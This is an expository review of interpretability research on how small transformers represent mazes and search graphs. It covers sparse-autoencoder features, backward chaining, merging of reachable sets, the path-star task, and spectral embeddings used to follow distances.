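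To find the features for a particular connection, the researchers first compared mazes that contained it with mazes that didn't. This worked for only some connections, because many unrelated features changed too. For each connection, they then trained a decision tree, which classifies examples using a series of yes-or-no tests on feature strengths. They trained each tree on 10,000 examples, half with the connection and half without, to predict from the features at a semicolon whether that connection had just appeared. The tests in the tree showed which features mattered.

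In Terry, each connection has its own feature, which identifies it almost perfectly. In Stan, each connection involves two features, one specific to that connection and one that appears at semicolons in general. A second SAE trained on Stan had the same two kinds of features, so this pattern is unlikely to be an accident of one SAE's training.

Spies and colleagues compared the SAE's feature directions with the vectors predicted by the formula above. In Stan, the two agreed closely after the researchers subtracted 0.6 times the general semicolon feature from each connection-specific feature. They chose 0.6 to give the best match, but adjusting a single number can do little to force agreement across dozens of connections.

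They also tested whether the heads produce the features, because the SAE reads the stream after the first layer's MLP, which could have changed what the heads wrote. For each connection, they replaced one head's output at the semicolon with its average from 500 examples without that connection, then measured how much the SAE feature changed. In Stan, the heads affected the cells predicted from their weights, with the same chessboard division. Replacing head outputs also changed the features in Terry, but the researchers couldn't find a clear division of work among its heads.

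The researchers can therefore explain much more of how Stan builds its map than of how Terry does. Neither SAE is fully explained, though. The most common features in both models are spread over many inputs, and the researchers found them harder to interpret than the connection features.

### Opening a passage inside the model

This evidence shows that the first layer writes the connections, but not that later layers use them. Spies and colleagues tested whether they do by switching connection features on and off while leaving the text unchanged. In the example maze, switching on the feature for (0,0) ↔ (1,0) should make the model go straight from the origin to the target instead of taking the five-move route.

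To add a connection, the researchers set its feature to the highest value they had seen in a small sample of mazes. They did this at every semicolon, because a connection that isn't in the list has no semicolon of its own. To remove a connection, they set its feature to zero. They ran 200 examples for each connection and counted only mazes that the model had originally solved. An intervention succeeded if the model then behaved as though the connection had been added or removed. In one example, switching on the feature for (1,2) ↔ (1,3) made Terry use a passage that wasn't in the list.

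General damage to the model would be unlikely to produce the particular new path repeatedly, so the successful interventions are good evidence that later layers use these features as signals of open passages. Activation strength also matters, since switching features on at a fixed value of 10 mostly worked less well than using each feature's own maximum.

Adding connections worked better than removing them. Spies and colleagues suggest that the models rely more on signs that a connection is present than on signs that it is absent. This would fit the input format, which lists passages but not walls. But differences between the two interventions could also explain the result. Adding a connection puts its feature at every semicolon, perhaps 24 or more of them, while removing one deletes a signal that is normally present at only one semicolon. The input text also still contains the removed connection,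 so later layers could recover it from the cell tokens. Switching a feature on at only one semicolon would make the comparison fairer.

The comparison also depends entirely on Terry. Every removal failed in Stan, but the mazes for this test included an extra connection for the researchers to remove, which made the prompts longer than any in Stan's training data. Stan can't solve such mazes even without an intervention, so its failures aren't evidence about whether removing a feature is harder than adding one.

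Stan fails when the text contains more connections than its training examples did. But when the researchers left the text at its normal length and switched on an extra connection inside the model, Stan used it correctly in 35% of cases. This suggests that Stan's later layers can sometimes handle a map with more connections than usual, and that much of the difficulty with longer mazes comes from reading the text. The later layers may also have limits, since 35% is still a low success rate.

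### Why Stan needs two features

Stan and Terry use different methods to encode where a token comes in the text. Stan adds position vectors to the embeddings in the usual way, with one learned vector for each of 512 positions. The table of vectors contains 512 × 512 = 262,144 numbers, which is exactly the difference between the two models' parameter counts. Terry uses rotary encoding, which adds nothing to the residual stream. Instead, each attention head rotates its query and key vectors by angles that depend on their positions. If R_i is the rotation at position i, the match between a query q at position i and a key k at position j is

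(R_i q) · (R_j k) = q · (R_{j−i} k)

so it depends on the distance between the tokens, not on where they are in the text. For Terry, "one place back" is the same relation at position 8 and position 136. Stan has to learn it separately for each position.

Up to about position 100, Stan's heads attend one and three places back from each semicolon, where the two cells of that connection are. After that, they attend five and seven places back, to the cells of the previous connection. This error probably explains part of Stan's trouble with long lists. A full 5×5 maze has 24 connections, which take about 96 tokens to list, so Stan's training data may have included few semicolons at later positions.

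However, the shift can't explain the whole failure. Each late semicolon would hold the connection before its own, so the model would store one connection twice and lose only the last one in the list. Many routes don't use that last connection, yet only the study's models with rotary encoding could solve any of these longer mazes. Learned positions must therefore cause other problems too, perhaps in how later layers find the semicolons or the target.

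Spies and colleagues think that learned position vectors also produce Stan's two-feature code. These vectors share the residual stream with everything else, and the researchers suggest that Stan doesn't fully separate them from the map. Terry adds no position vectors to the stream, which may be why a single direction can represent a connection. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on one model of each kind, and the two models also have different numbers of heads. A second training run with learned positions might also have produced a different code, so testing the explanation would require several models of each type.

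The two-feature code could explain why earlier attempts to edit maze models along probe directions failed. A probe finds the single direction that best predicts a connection, and in a model like Stan, that direction mixes the connection's own feature with the general semicolon feature. Moving along it changes both features, which could disrupt how later layers use the semicolon, even if the probe predicts the connection perfectly. The SAE separates the two features, so researchers can increase one without changing the other.

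Another possible explanation is that the 2023 probes read the map at the marker that opens the path, while the successful interventions changed the semicolons. If later layers get the connections from the semicolons, editing a copy of the map elsewhere might do nothing, however well the direction separates the features. Using probes to edit Terry's semicolons would help decide between these explanations. If the two-feature code is the problem, those edits should work.

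### From the map to the route

The order of the text limits where the model can compute a route. Attention moves information only from earlier tokens to later ones, and the list of connections comes before the origin and target. The semicolons in that list can therefore store a map but not a route, because information about the goal can't reach them. The model can combine the map with the goal only once it has processed the target, either in the last few tokens of the prompt or as it writes the path.

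How a maze-solving model builds a map from a list of connections is unknown. Before their experiments, members of the same team set out several possibilities in *Understanding mesa optimization using toy models*. A model might discard dead ends until only the route remains, follow several paths in parallel, or treat a whole corridor as a single step. They also expected a model to need at least two attention layers to find a cell's open neighbours, one to find the cell in the list and another to find the cells connected to it. Stan and Terry gather each connection in their first layer, but Spies and colleagues don't identify the heads that look up the connections afterwards. The adjacency head might do something similar, but it belongs to a different model and has not passed a causal test.

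Behaviour offers only a few clues. The larger 2023 model gets the first step wrong much more often than later ones. Most later steps just continue along a corridor, but the first can require a choice between several exits, with no previous cell to rule one out. The first step therefore depends most on information about which way leads to the target. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) takes a more direct approach, measuring how much of a transformer's attention to connections falls on the path between target and origin. Attention should fall there if the model works backwards, but attention alone would again be correlational evidence.

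If the researchers switched on (0,0) ↔ (1,0) in the example maze, the added passage would create two routes to the target, one with a single move and one with five. The training mazes have no loops, so they never require a choice between routes. A model that takes the new passage might have compared the lengths of the routes, or it might simply tend to move to an open neighbour close to the target. Beckmann and colleagues argue that world modeling requires a model to use its map to guide its next move, as well as to recover the map. In Stan and Terry, this use of the map happens somewhere in the five layers after the first, and the algorithm is still unknown.

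## Can a transformer search for a route within its layers?

Researchers know more about how models search simple graphs than about how Stan and Terry find a route. A transformer predicts each token in a single forward pass, which goes through each layer once, so any search has to work within a fixed number of layers.

Suppose a model has to find the way from A to I in a graph that contains this chain of eight edges:

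A → B → C → D → E → F → G → H → I

Suppose a model must find a route from A to I. One edge from A leads to B, which connects to I through a chain of edges ending at H. Another leads to a dead end, X, so the right first move is B. Working backward from I, an attention head can look up one edge and find that H leads to I. Looking up the edge into H requires that result, so it has to happen in a later layer. If a search advances one edge per layer, the number of layers limits its reach, however wide the layers are.

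A model can get around this limit by doing many lookups in parallel and joining the results. It can also write intermediate results as tokens, since it runs another forward pass for each new token.

### Climbing from the goal

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer model with one attention head per layer on binary trees of 16 nodes. The prompt lists the edges, then the goal (always a leaf), then the root, and the model has to write the path from root to goal. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the exact path for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

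The researchers concluded that the model works backwards from the goal, which they call backward chaining. This is the easier direction in a tree because a node can have two children but at most one parent.

The first layer's attention head brings both ends of each edge together at one position. For the edge H → I, it copies H to the token for I. It also copies the goal to the last token of the prompt. Linear probes support both claims. The F1 score for reading a whole edge at its target token rose from 0.11 before this layer to 1.00 after it, and the score for reading the goal at the path tokens rose from 0.03 to 1.00.

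Each later layer can then climb one edge. Its head finds the edge that ends at the node most recently added to the last token and copies that edge's source. Brinkmann and colleagues call this a deduction head. Starting from I, the head in layer 2 adds H, the head in layer 3 adds G, and so on. A model with L layers can climb L − 1 edges this way, so this one can climb five. The eight-edge chain would need eight climbing layers after the preparatory one. Seven steps would find B, and the eighth would confirm that B comes directly after A.

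To test this account, the researchers used causal scrubbing, which swaps activations that should be interchangeable if a hypothesis is true. If the head in layer 4 writes the node three edges above the goal, its output should be the same for any two trees that have F in that place, even if the rest of the trees differ. The researchers swapped such outputs and measured how much of the model's performance survived:

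score = (loss after swapping − loss of random guessing) / (original loss − loss of random guessing)

The score is 1 if the swap does no harm and 0 if the model does no better than guessing. It was close to 1 for paths of up to five edges. This result is strong evidence because the swap tests what each head contributes, not just whether the head matters.

The setting makes the task easier. The model has separate tokens for a node as the source of an edge and as its target, and the researchers analysed only edge lists that run from the leaves up to the root. Sheshadri, Levoso and colleagues had earlier seen similar attention patterns in a model trained on graphs with several routes between nodes (*Interpreting Planning in Transformers*, 2023), so the procedure may not be specific to trees. They suggested that MLP layers detect when the climb has reached the current node, but didn't test this.

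### Paths longer than the layers allow

On longer paths, causal scrubbing still worked for the first four layers. Swapping the outputs of heads in the last two layers made the model assign high probability to wrong answers, so those heads must be doing something else.

Brinkmann and colleagues found that the model also climbs from other nodes at the same time. It stores these partial paths at tokens whose own content it no longer needs, such as commas, which the researchers call register tokens. The last two layers can then merge the partial paths. In the eight-edge chain, layers 2 to 4 would take the last token from I up to F. If one register token held the path from F up to C, and another the path from C up to A, two merges would complete the route.

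A probe read the expected partial paths from the registers after layer 4 with an F1 score of about 0.93. But the researchers had worked out the expected paths from the model's attention patterns, so this result mainly confirms that the heads copied what they attended to. Patching gives better evidence that the model uses the registers. When the researchers replaced the registers' contents with those from another tree, predictions didn't change when the goal was up to four edges away and barely changed at five, but they changed substantially at greater distances. A more specific test would insert a false partial path and check whether the model takes the turn that path implies.

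The model has a cruder method too. In the last two layers, the heads attend to every edge except those that leave the current node. Each edge they attend to lowers the logit of its target and raises the logit of its source. If each effect counts as one point, the scores are:

| Node | As a target | As a source | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child of the current node, with one child of its own | 0 | +1 | +1 |
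| Child of the current node, a leaf | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Node elsewhere, with one child | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Leaf elsewhere | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The model therefore favours a neighbour that leads to further nodes over one that doesn't. This is a good guess when the goal is far away, because a leaf next to the current node can't be on the route. In the example, it picks B over X without finding I. So a correct first move is weak evidence of search unless the wrong branches are long enough to make such guesses fail.

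### Merging reachable sets

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on directed graphs without cycles, asking only for the next node on a path to the goal. They designed "balanced" graphs that cover short and long searches equally often and make simple rules of thumb useless. A six-layer model trained on balanced graphs of up to 41 nodes was nearly perfect on new ones. A model trained on ordinary random graphs did poorly on longer searches, because such graphs seldom require them.

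The researchers think that the balanced model searches from every node at once. Each node's vector stores the set of nodes reachable from it, and each layer merges that set with the set of a node at its boundary. In the eight-edge chain from A to I, if an earlier layer has already joined the two ends of each edge, A's set includes B and B's set includes C. The first merge extends A's set to C, two edges away. By then C's set extends to E, so the second merge extends A's set to E. E's set then extends to I, so the third merge extends A's set to I.

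| Layers after preparing the edges | Backward chaining from I has reached | Merging has extended A's set to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | I | B |
| 1 | H | C |
| 2 | G | E |
| 3 | F | I |
| 8 | A | already complete |

Merging therefore takes three layers where backward chaining takes eight. After k layers, merging can cover 2ᵏ edges instead of k, so a chain of 100 edges would need only seven layers. The third merge works only because the model has already built a set for E. The nodes halfway along the route can't be identified in advance, so the model has to build a set for every node. Each set could instead hold the nodes from which its node can be reached.

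To extract this procedure, Saparov and colleagues reconstructed the model's computation separately for each input:

1. They set each attention weight to zero, then to a large value, and recorded which changes lowered the logit of the model's answer or altered an important attention weight in a later layer.
2. For each important weight, they replaced node names with a name that wasn't in the graph and erased position information. This showed which facts about the input had made one token attend to another.
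3. Starting from the first layer, they checked that earlier attention steps could have delivered those facts to the two tokens. They kept only the steps that formed an unbroken chain to the answer.

They counted an input as explained if such chains of merges connected every node on the route to the final prediction. This was true of almost all 2,000 test inputs for the trained models, but not for a model with random weights. The method detects merging well, but the researchers discarded attention steps that fitted neither merging nor copying from nodes reachable from the start or goal. So, as they acknowledge, the model could also be using other procedures.

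Nodes often merged a set that wasn't the largest available. Six layers are more than the longest searches in these graphs require, so training doesn't reward doubling with every merge. A model trained on searches of up to 12 steps also solved searches of 13 and 14 steps, but no longer ones, although four full doublings would cover 16.

This model also differs from GPT in that its tokens can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. In a GPT-style model, the token for B → C can't collect information from A → B if A → B comes later in the list. This may be why Brinkmann's model uses register tokens, since it has to search lists in which the edges nearer the root come last.

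### Larger graphs stay hard

Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer models from 14 random starting points for each graph size, with 236 million examples per run. As the graphs grew, the share of runs that learned the training task fell towards zero. If reach doubles with each layer, depth shouldn't be a problem for small graphs. A graph of 31 nodes has no path longer than 30 edges, and five merging layers can cover 32.

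More parameters didn't help. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, larger models reached an early plateau sooner, but the training they needed to get past it had no clear relation to their size. GPT-style models with rotary position encoding had the same difficulty. All of these models were small, and the researchers say much larger ones might still learn to search.

We therefore distinguish what a network can express from what it learns. A network can express a procedure if some setting of its weights carries it out. Whether training finds that setting depends on the data, the objective and the starting weights. Saparov's networks had enough layers to merge sets across the whole graph, so their failures on larger graphs were failures of learning.

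### Writing the search out

A model that writes its search as tokens needs far fewer layers, because each forward pass only has to choose one move. In depth-first search, the model moves to a child it hasn't visited, or returns to the parent if no unvisited child remains. In the example, it might write "A X A B C D E F G H I", trying X first and then returning to A.

*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) proves that two layers are enough for this on any directed graph, including those with cycles. The first layer copies the preceding token into each position, so each edge's target also holds its source, and each step of the written search also holds the previous node. The second layer has two heads. The forward head adds a score, say 2, to every child of the current node and subtracts 2 from a node's score for each time it already appears in the search. The backtracking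 head adds a smaller score, say 1, to the parent.

When the search first reaches X, X has no children to score, so A has the highest score, 1. When the search returns to A, the two forward scores for X cancel, and B has the highest score, 2. To find the parent, the backtracking head compares the moves into and out of the current node. If the search has gone from B into a dead end and returned, those two moves cancel, leaving only the original arrival from A. Negative totals count as zero, so the model can still return to the parent even though it has visited it before.

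One layer can't search for a route efficiently. An edge's source and target are in different tokens, and without an earlier layer to join them, the final position has to gather information about every edge at once. Ma and Sojoudi measure the required capacity as the number of heads times the vector width times the numerical precision. For N nodes and about N² edges, it must grow at least in proportion to N² with one layer, but only to N log N with two. For 1,000 nodes, this is roughly a million versus 10,000, ignoring constant factors. The bound is much weaker for a tree, which has only N − 1 edges. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* constructs a one-layer transformer that writes out the path from a tree's goal to its root.

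Further layers let the model look ahead before each move. Ma and Sojoudi construct networks of k ≥ 3 layers that can check whether a child leads to the goal within a horizon of

1 + 2^(k−3) edges

from the current node. The horizon is two edges with three layers, five with five layers and nine with six. Six layers would therefore avoid the detour to X. Three of them double the reach, as in the merging example, while the others prepare the edges, collect neighbours and choose the move. Like Saparov's model, these networks need tokens that can attend in both directions. The check also doesn't guarantee a shortest path, or a much faster search in the worst case.

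Ma and Sojoudi also prove that training can find the two-layer search, but under restrictive conditions. They fix the first layer and much of the second, and train only the matrices that determine where the second layer's two heads attend. The training data is one small graph with its nodes relabelled in every possible way, and the starting weights must satisfy particular inequalities. The forward score then grows twice as fast as the backtracking score, so the model learns to move to an unvisited child before backtracking. The trained model generalises to every directed graph with the same number of nodes.

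In an experiment with 16 nodes, the researchers tested 64,325 search states from 300 random graphs. The model took longest to learn to handle nodes that have an edge back to their parent, because both heads then raise the parent's score. The proof shows that gradient descent can learn the last part of the mechanism when the rest is already in place. It doesn't cover learning the first layer, and there is no such proof for the look-ahead networks.

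Writing out the search removes the depth limit. When Saparov and colleagues trained whole models to continue depth-first searches, three layers were enough at every graph size they tried. But larger graphs were harder to learn, and larger models needed more computation without learning the task more easily. The same was true when they split each step into choosing a visited node and then choosing one of its children.

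### Why the first step is the hard one

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argue in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that next-token training can itself prevent a model from learning to plan. Their path-star task uses a graph with several arms of equal length that meet only at the start. The prompt lists the edges in random order and names the start and the goal, at the end of one arm. The model has to write out that arm.

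Suppose the eight-edge chain is one of two such arms. In training, the model predicts each node given the correct earlier nodes, a method called teacher forcing. To predict C after "A B", it only needs to look up the one edge that leaves B. The same shortcut works for every later node, so seven of the eight predictions need no information about the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

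Only the choice of B requires a search, so once the model has learned the shortcut, that one token provides the only remaining training signal for learning to search. If each of the eight backward steps could be any of ten candidate operations, there would be 10⁸ combinations, and a combination with even one wrong step would usually give the wrong first node. Training would therefore not reward a partly correct procedure, which it could otherwise improve. This argument assumes that the learner has to try whole combinations, so it explains why the task might be hard but doesn't prove that gradient descent must fail.

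The experiments fit the argument. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained small and large GPT-2 models, as well as Mamba, which isn't a transformer. On new graphs of the same size with d arms, the models found the right path about 1/d of the time, no better than picking an arm at random. When the researchers supplied a random first node, the models nearly always followed that arm to its end, even if the goal was on another arm. The first step was also the hardest for the larger maze model.

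Yet models could easily learn to write the path backwards from the goal, since each node has only one predecessor. The researchers also replaced the correct earlier nodes with dummy tokens, which makes the shortcut impossible. Most models then failed to fit even the training data, but some solved the smaller graphs. In one of the successful models, accuracy improved first for the nodes nearest the goal, as it would if the model had learned to work backwards.

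### Making the first step learnable

In *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, Frydenlund (2024) proved that a GPT-style model can solve the task, so the failure doesn't come from a lack of expressive power. He did this by writing programs in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to transformer layers. One algorithm needs a number of layers proportional to the arm's length, and another needs only about the logarithm of that length.

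He also trained models to predict only the first node, which removes the shortcut completely, and they still failed. So the shortcut doesn't directly interfere with a solution the model would otherwise find. This result is compatible with Bachmann and Nagarajan's argument, since the later nodes are missing from the training signal in both cases, but it doesn't explain why a single target is so hard to learn from.

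Frydenlund's second study gives a partial answer. In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) got GPT-style models to solve small path-star graphs after any of several modest changes to the training, including:

- hiding or replacing some of the earlier path nodes
- training on trees with side branches, then testing on path-stars
- sometimes naming a target partway along the arm
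- mixing graphs of different sizes.

Frydenlund argues that these changes all add easier versions of the same problem. If the target is sometimes C, for example, the model can learn to trace two edges back to A before it has to trace eight. Several of the changes leave the shortcut available, so training doesn't need to prevent it. In his view, this also explains why Saparov's models could learn to search, since they trained on graphs of many shapes and sizes.

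The same explanation fits Brinkmann's trees. The model often has to choose a branch after the first step as well, and some of those choices are only an edge or two from the goal. Such choices could teach it short climbs before long ones. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), models trained to predict the next token stayed at 50% accuracy on graphs with two arms of five nodes each, however much data was used. On trees that branch at every intermediate node, accuracy improved with more data and larger models. Training to predict two tokens at once solved the two-arm task, so the training objective also matters.

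Frydenlund's results refute the claim that ordinary next-token training can't learn this task, and they weaken Bachmann and Nagarajan's conjecture that the same failure affects more complex work, such as planning a story. But his methods all stop working as the arms become longer or more numerous. In one experiment, he asked models to list the first and last nodes of every arm before writing the path, and only 4 of 80 runs succeeded. The models could often identify the first node of an arm but not the last, although following an arm to its end involves no choices. Frydenlund concludes that reconstructing a path from shuffled edges is harder than deciding which path to take.

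## Can a model find a route by distance, without searching?

A model can find a route without searching if it has a rough estimate of each node's distance from the goal. It can compare the neighbours of the current node, step to the one nearest the goal, and repeat. Each move takes one comparison, however long the route is, so one or two layers may be enough.

With exact path lengths, this greedy rule would never fail, because a node five edges from the goal always has a neighbour four edges from it. But a table of exact lengths for 1,000 nodes has a million entries. Several models seem instead to give each node or edge a vector, arranged so that closeness approximates path length. The greedy rule fails where this approximation is wrong. Beckmann and colleagues found a coarser signal in the taxi model, which favours legal moves in the direction of the destination.

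### A layout worked by hand

Take a chain P – Q – R – C that splits at C into two arms, C – F – G and C – X – Y. One standard layout gives each node a number x so that neighbours get similar numbers. It minimises

Σ (x_u − x_v)², summed over all edges u – v

while the numbers must add up to zero and their squares to a fixed total, so they can't all be equal. The solution is an eigenvector of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix with each node's number of neighbours on the diagonal and −1 for each edge. The next eigenvector supplies a second coordinate:

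| Node | P | Q | R | C | F | G | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | −5.6 | −4.2 | −1.8 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Second coordinate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | −0.6 | −1.0 |

The first coordinate alone is enough to find the route from G to P. At C, the walker can go to R (−1.8), to X (2.3), or back to F (2.3). R's coordinate is nearest to P's (−5.6), so the walker goes to R, and the same rule then leads it correctly to P.

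The walker fails to get from P to G. It reaches C, where F and X are both 0.7 from the goal. If it picks X, its next step is Y, a dead end with the same coordinate as G. It then goes back and forth between X and Y. The second coordinate solves this by separating the two arms.

Directed graphs add another difficulty, because distance is the same in both directions but an edge can be followed in only one. A node one edge past the goal looks close even if no route leads back to the goal.

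### A one-layer model that adds two vectors

Khona, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Understanding of Stepwise Inference in Transformers*, trained small GPT-style models on a fixed 200-node directed graph without cycles. The prompt contains only the goal and start nodes, so the model has to store the graph in its weights. The training data included every edge as a one-step path.

To find the algorithm, the researchers reduced the model to a single attention head with no MLP layer. The head attended mainly to the goal g and the current node i, which suggested a simplified procedure:

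1. Use the head's value matrix to turn the goal and the current node into vectors v_g and v_i.
2. Add the two vectors.
3. Move to the node k whose token embedding e_k has the largest inner product with the sum.

The score of each candidate node therefore has two parts:

score(k) = v_i · e_k + v_g · e_k

The first part can pick out the nodes that i leads to, and the second can rank them by closeness to the goal. An ideal predictor would do the same, since by Bayes' rule log P(k | i, g) equals log P(k | i) + log P(g | k), plus a term that is the same for every k. The two abilities seem to develop separately. In training, a two-layer model first learned to avoid edges that don't exist, then started learning to reach the goal at around the 200th step.

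On 500 held-out pairs of nodes, the simplified procedure was right 99.8% of the time and the full model 99.6%. Since many pairs have several valid routes, two different algorithms could both score this well. The researchers therefore compared the routes on 2,000 held-out pairs, and the procedure and the model produced the same route for over 75% of them.

This is good evidence about which tokens matter, but weaker evidence about what the vectors mean, because the simplified procedure uses the model's own weights. If a one-layer model attends to two tokens, its output will be close to a sum of two contributions whatever those contributions represent. The evidence for distance is that v_g · e_k tends to fall as the average path from k to the goal gets longer. The trained models also tend to produce routes shorter than the average route between the same two nodes. Both findings are correlational,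 since Khona and colleagues didn't edit the vectors to see whether the route changed.

A layout with about 20 dimensions was enough for the model to generalise to all held-out pairs in the 200-node graph. With fewer dimensions, its accuracy fell abruptly.

### Distance, or a record of past routes?

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *ALPINE*, arrived at nearly the same sum but interpreted it differently. They also stored a fixed graph in a model's weights. For a simplified one-layer transformer that attends only to the target t, the logit of the next node k is

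logit(k) = W_M[i, k] + W_V[t, k]

W_M, in the feed-forward layer, learns which nodes follow i (adjacency). W_V, the attention head's value matrix, learns which nodes can lead to t (reachability). Reachability is yes-or-no, so this model needs no measure of distance.

Wang and colleagues proved that training teaches the simplified model only the reachability that it observes. The gradient of the loss for a reachability weight is

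∂loss/∂W_V[t, k] = (how often the model predicts k on paths to t) − (how often k comes next on those paths)

If k never comes next on a training path to t, the second term is zero and the first is positive. Training then keeps lowering the weight, even if k can reach t.

Suppose the training paths include A → B → C and Z → C → D → E. Joining them gives a route from A to E. When the model has to make the first move from A, W_M gives a high score to B, but no training path to E contains B. The nodes that score highly in W_V are C, D and E, none of which directly follows A. Because no node scores highly on both, the model might pick a different successor of A, or jump straight to C along an edge that doesn't exist.

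In trained models, the weights for nodes that can reach the target, but never did so in the training paths, were almost the same as those for nodes that can't reach it. Accuracy was usually much lower when neither the source nor any of its successors had appeared on a training path to the target. Models with six layers and six heads had the same problem.

Wang and colleagues blame the training objective, because the lowest loss comes from copying the frequencies in the data. But *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), which analyses the same task, shows that the loss depends only on the model's predictions for combinations of current node and target that occur in the data. The simplified model fails because it uses the same weight W_V[t, k] at every current node, so evidence from one node lowers the score at every node. A deeper model could in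 principle treat an unseen combination differently without raising its loss, so the failure of the six-layer models needs a further explanation.

Khona's model may also rely partly on a record of past routes. In several of the paper's experiments, the training data contained every path for a fifth of the connected node pairs, so in many held-out pairs, the start node would have a successor that had appeared in training on a path to the goal. The correlation with path length suggests that the model uses a graded measure of distance, but it could achieve a high success rate on new pairs without one.

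A model that adds scores like this also has no obvious way to detect an illegal move. Feng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Abort in Transformer Planning*, proved that adding a score for the previous node to one for the current node can't detect illegal moves in general. If p → i and q → j are edges but p → j and q → i are not, the scores of the two legal moves add up to the same total as those of the two illegal ones, so no threshold separates them. The researchers then trained models to output an abort token after an illegal move. In the wider models, attention to the previous node rose from 0.88 to 2.52 times the average for other nodes on the path. A model seems to need the previous node to check the last move, though not to choose the next one.

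### A geometry that training didn't ask for

*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) reports models that do infer connections they never saw. Next-token training had previously failed on path-star graphs when the graph was in the prompt. The researchers instead had the model memorise one large path-star graph in its weights.

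The training data contained every edge, plus the correct first node for 75% of the arms. The model was then given the end of an arm from the other 25% and had to name that arm's first node. It did this with up to 100% accuracy in graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, with arms of six to ten edges.

This is surprising if the model stores edges as a lookup table, which the researchers call associative memory. Each node would then have an arbitrary vector, and a weight matrix would record which nodes are adjacent:

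score(u, v) = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v)

The model would have to chain about ten lookups to get from the end of a ten-edge arm to its beginning, with no training signal for the intermediate steps. In geometric memory, the vectors encode which nodes are close, and in the simplest case the closeness score for nodes u and v is Φ(u) · Φ(v). If all the nodes in an arm have similar vectors, the model only needs to find the neighbour of the centre whose vector best matches the goal's.

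The learned embeddings had this structure, with the two ends of an arm more similar to each other than to the ends of other arms. This was true even when the researchers trained a model only on single edges, without ever presenting the two ends together or rewarding it for finding a route. After further training on the first-node task alone, such models also did well on unseen arms.

The researchers tested several explanations for why the model doesn't simply keep a lookup table:

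- **Lack of capacity.** With the embeddings frozen, small models could still memorise all the edges by lookup.
- **Ease of learning.** On small graphs, a lookup table formed after two steps of gradient descent, while the geometry took about 100.
- **Compactness.** For sparse graphs like these, a lookup table is at most about twice as complex as the geometry, and sometimes no more complex.

A simpler two-layer model gives a partial answer. It learned a layout based on a few leading eigenvectors of the graph, as in the hand-worked example, even when it had more dimensions than the graph had nodes. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect that transformers have the same tendency, mixed with some associative memory. Why the geometric layout prevails in deeper models remains an open question.

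Models with frozen embeddings failed to learn the multi-step task. This supports the idea that models use the geometry of their embeddings to find routes, although freezing the embeddings could hinder learning in other ways. The positive results also come from a narrow family of graphs, stars and star-like trees, and the large graphs required training on each edge in both directions.

These results conflict with ALPINE's, where models didn't learn unobserved reachability. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect the difference arises because ALPINE's models were trained only on whole paths, not on separate edges. That is plausible, but the studies also differ in their graphs and in whether the model sees edges reversed. Training on the same graph with and without separate edges would test this directly.

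### Computing distances for a new graph

If each prompt contains a new graph, the model can't learn the layout during training and has to compute it from the list of edges. In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer models to write shortest paths in undirected graphs of up to 10 nodes, and tested them on graphs that weren't in the training data. One-layer models couldn't learn the task.

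A marker token follows each edge in the prompt. In the second layer, one kind of head attends to the markers of edges that touch the current node, and another attends to the markers of edges that touch the target. The researchers therefore looked at how the first layer represents edges at these markers.

In a line graph, each edge of the original graph becomes a node, and two nodes are connected if their original edges share an endpoint. In the four-head model, the distances between edge representations in their top four principal components had a correlation of 0.92 with the distances between the same edges in the first four non-trivial eigenvectors of the line graph's Laplacian. Edges that are close in this eigenvector layout therefore tend to have similar representations.

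The correlation describes an average over 100 versions of each graph, with the nodes relabelled and the edges reshuffled. In a single prompt, an edge's marker can't contain information about edges listed later, so the layout the model uses is probably less accurate. Nearby edges also share nodes, which could make their representations similar even if the model doesn't calculate eigenvectors. Comparing the result with that of an untrained network would help measure this effect.

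From these findings, Cohen and colleagues derived an algorithm called Spectral Line Navigation (SLN):

1. Build the line graph and give each edge k coordinates, taken from the eigenvectors with the k smallest non-zero eigenvalues of its normalised Laplacian.
2. Collect the edges that touch the current node and the edges that touch the target.
3. Find the closest pair with one edge from each group.
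4. Follow the current node's edge in that pair, and repeat until the walker reaches the target.

SLN found a shortest path in 99.32% of test cases, compared with 99.42% for the model. One eigenvector was enough for roughly 80% of graphs, and for the others the researchers increased k until SLN succeeded. This gave SLN an advantage, because choosing k this way requires the right answer, which the model doesn't have. The hand-worked graph shows why k matters, since separating its two arms takes two coordinates. A fairer test would fix k in advance and check whether SLN and the model make the same mistakes.

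The researchers also predicted that a model would need more dimensions than the graph has edges. On graphs with up to 45 edges, models with 64 or more dimensions learned the task, but one with 32 failed. The 32-dimension model succeeded when graphs had at most 25 edges, but not when they had up to 35. These results fit SLN, but any algorithm that keeps the edges separate could have a similar limit.

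### How to tell distance-following from search

The type of graph doesn't settle which algorithm a model uses. When a small star graph is in the prompt, Huang and colleagues found that models trained to predict several tokens at once reason backwards from the end of the path. The two algorithms do, however, predict different errors and different responses to interventions:

| Test | Following distances | Searching layer by layer |
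|---|---|---|
| Make the route longer than the layers can search | no sudden drop in accuracy | falls back on guessing |
| Add a dead end that looks close to the goal in the vector space | takes the dead end | avoids it if the goal is within reach |
| Move one neighbour's vector closer to the goal's | turns towards that neighbour | no change |
| After the first layer, replace edges in the middle of the route | no change | loses the route |
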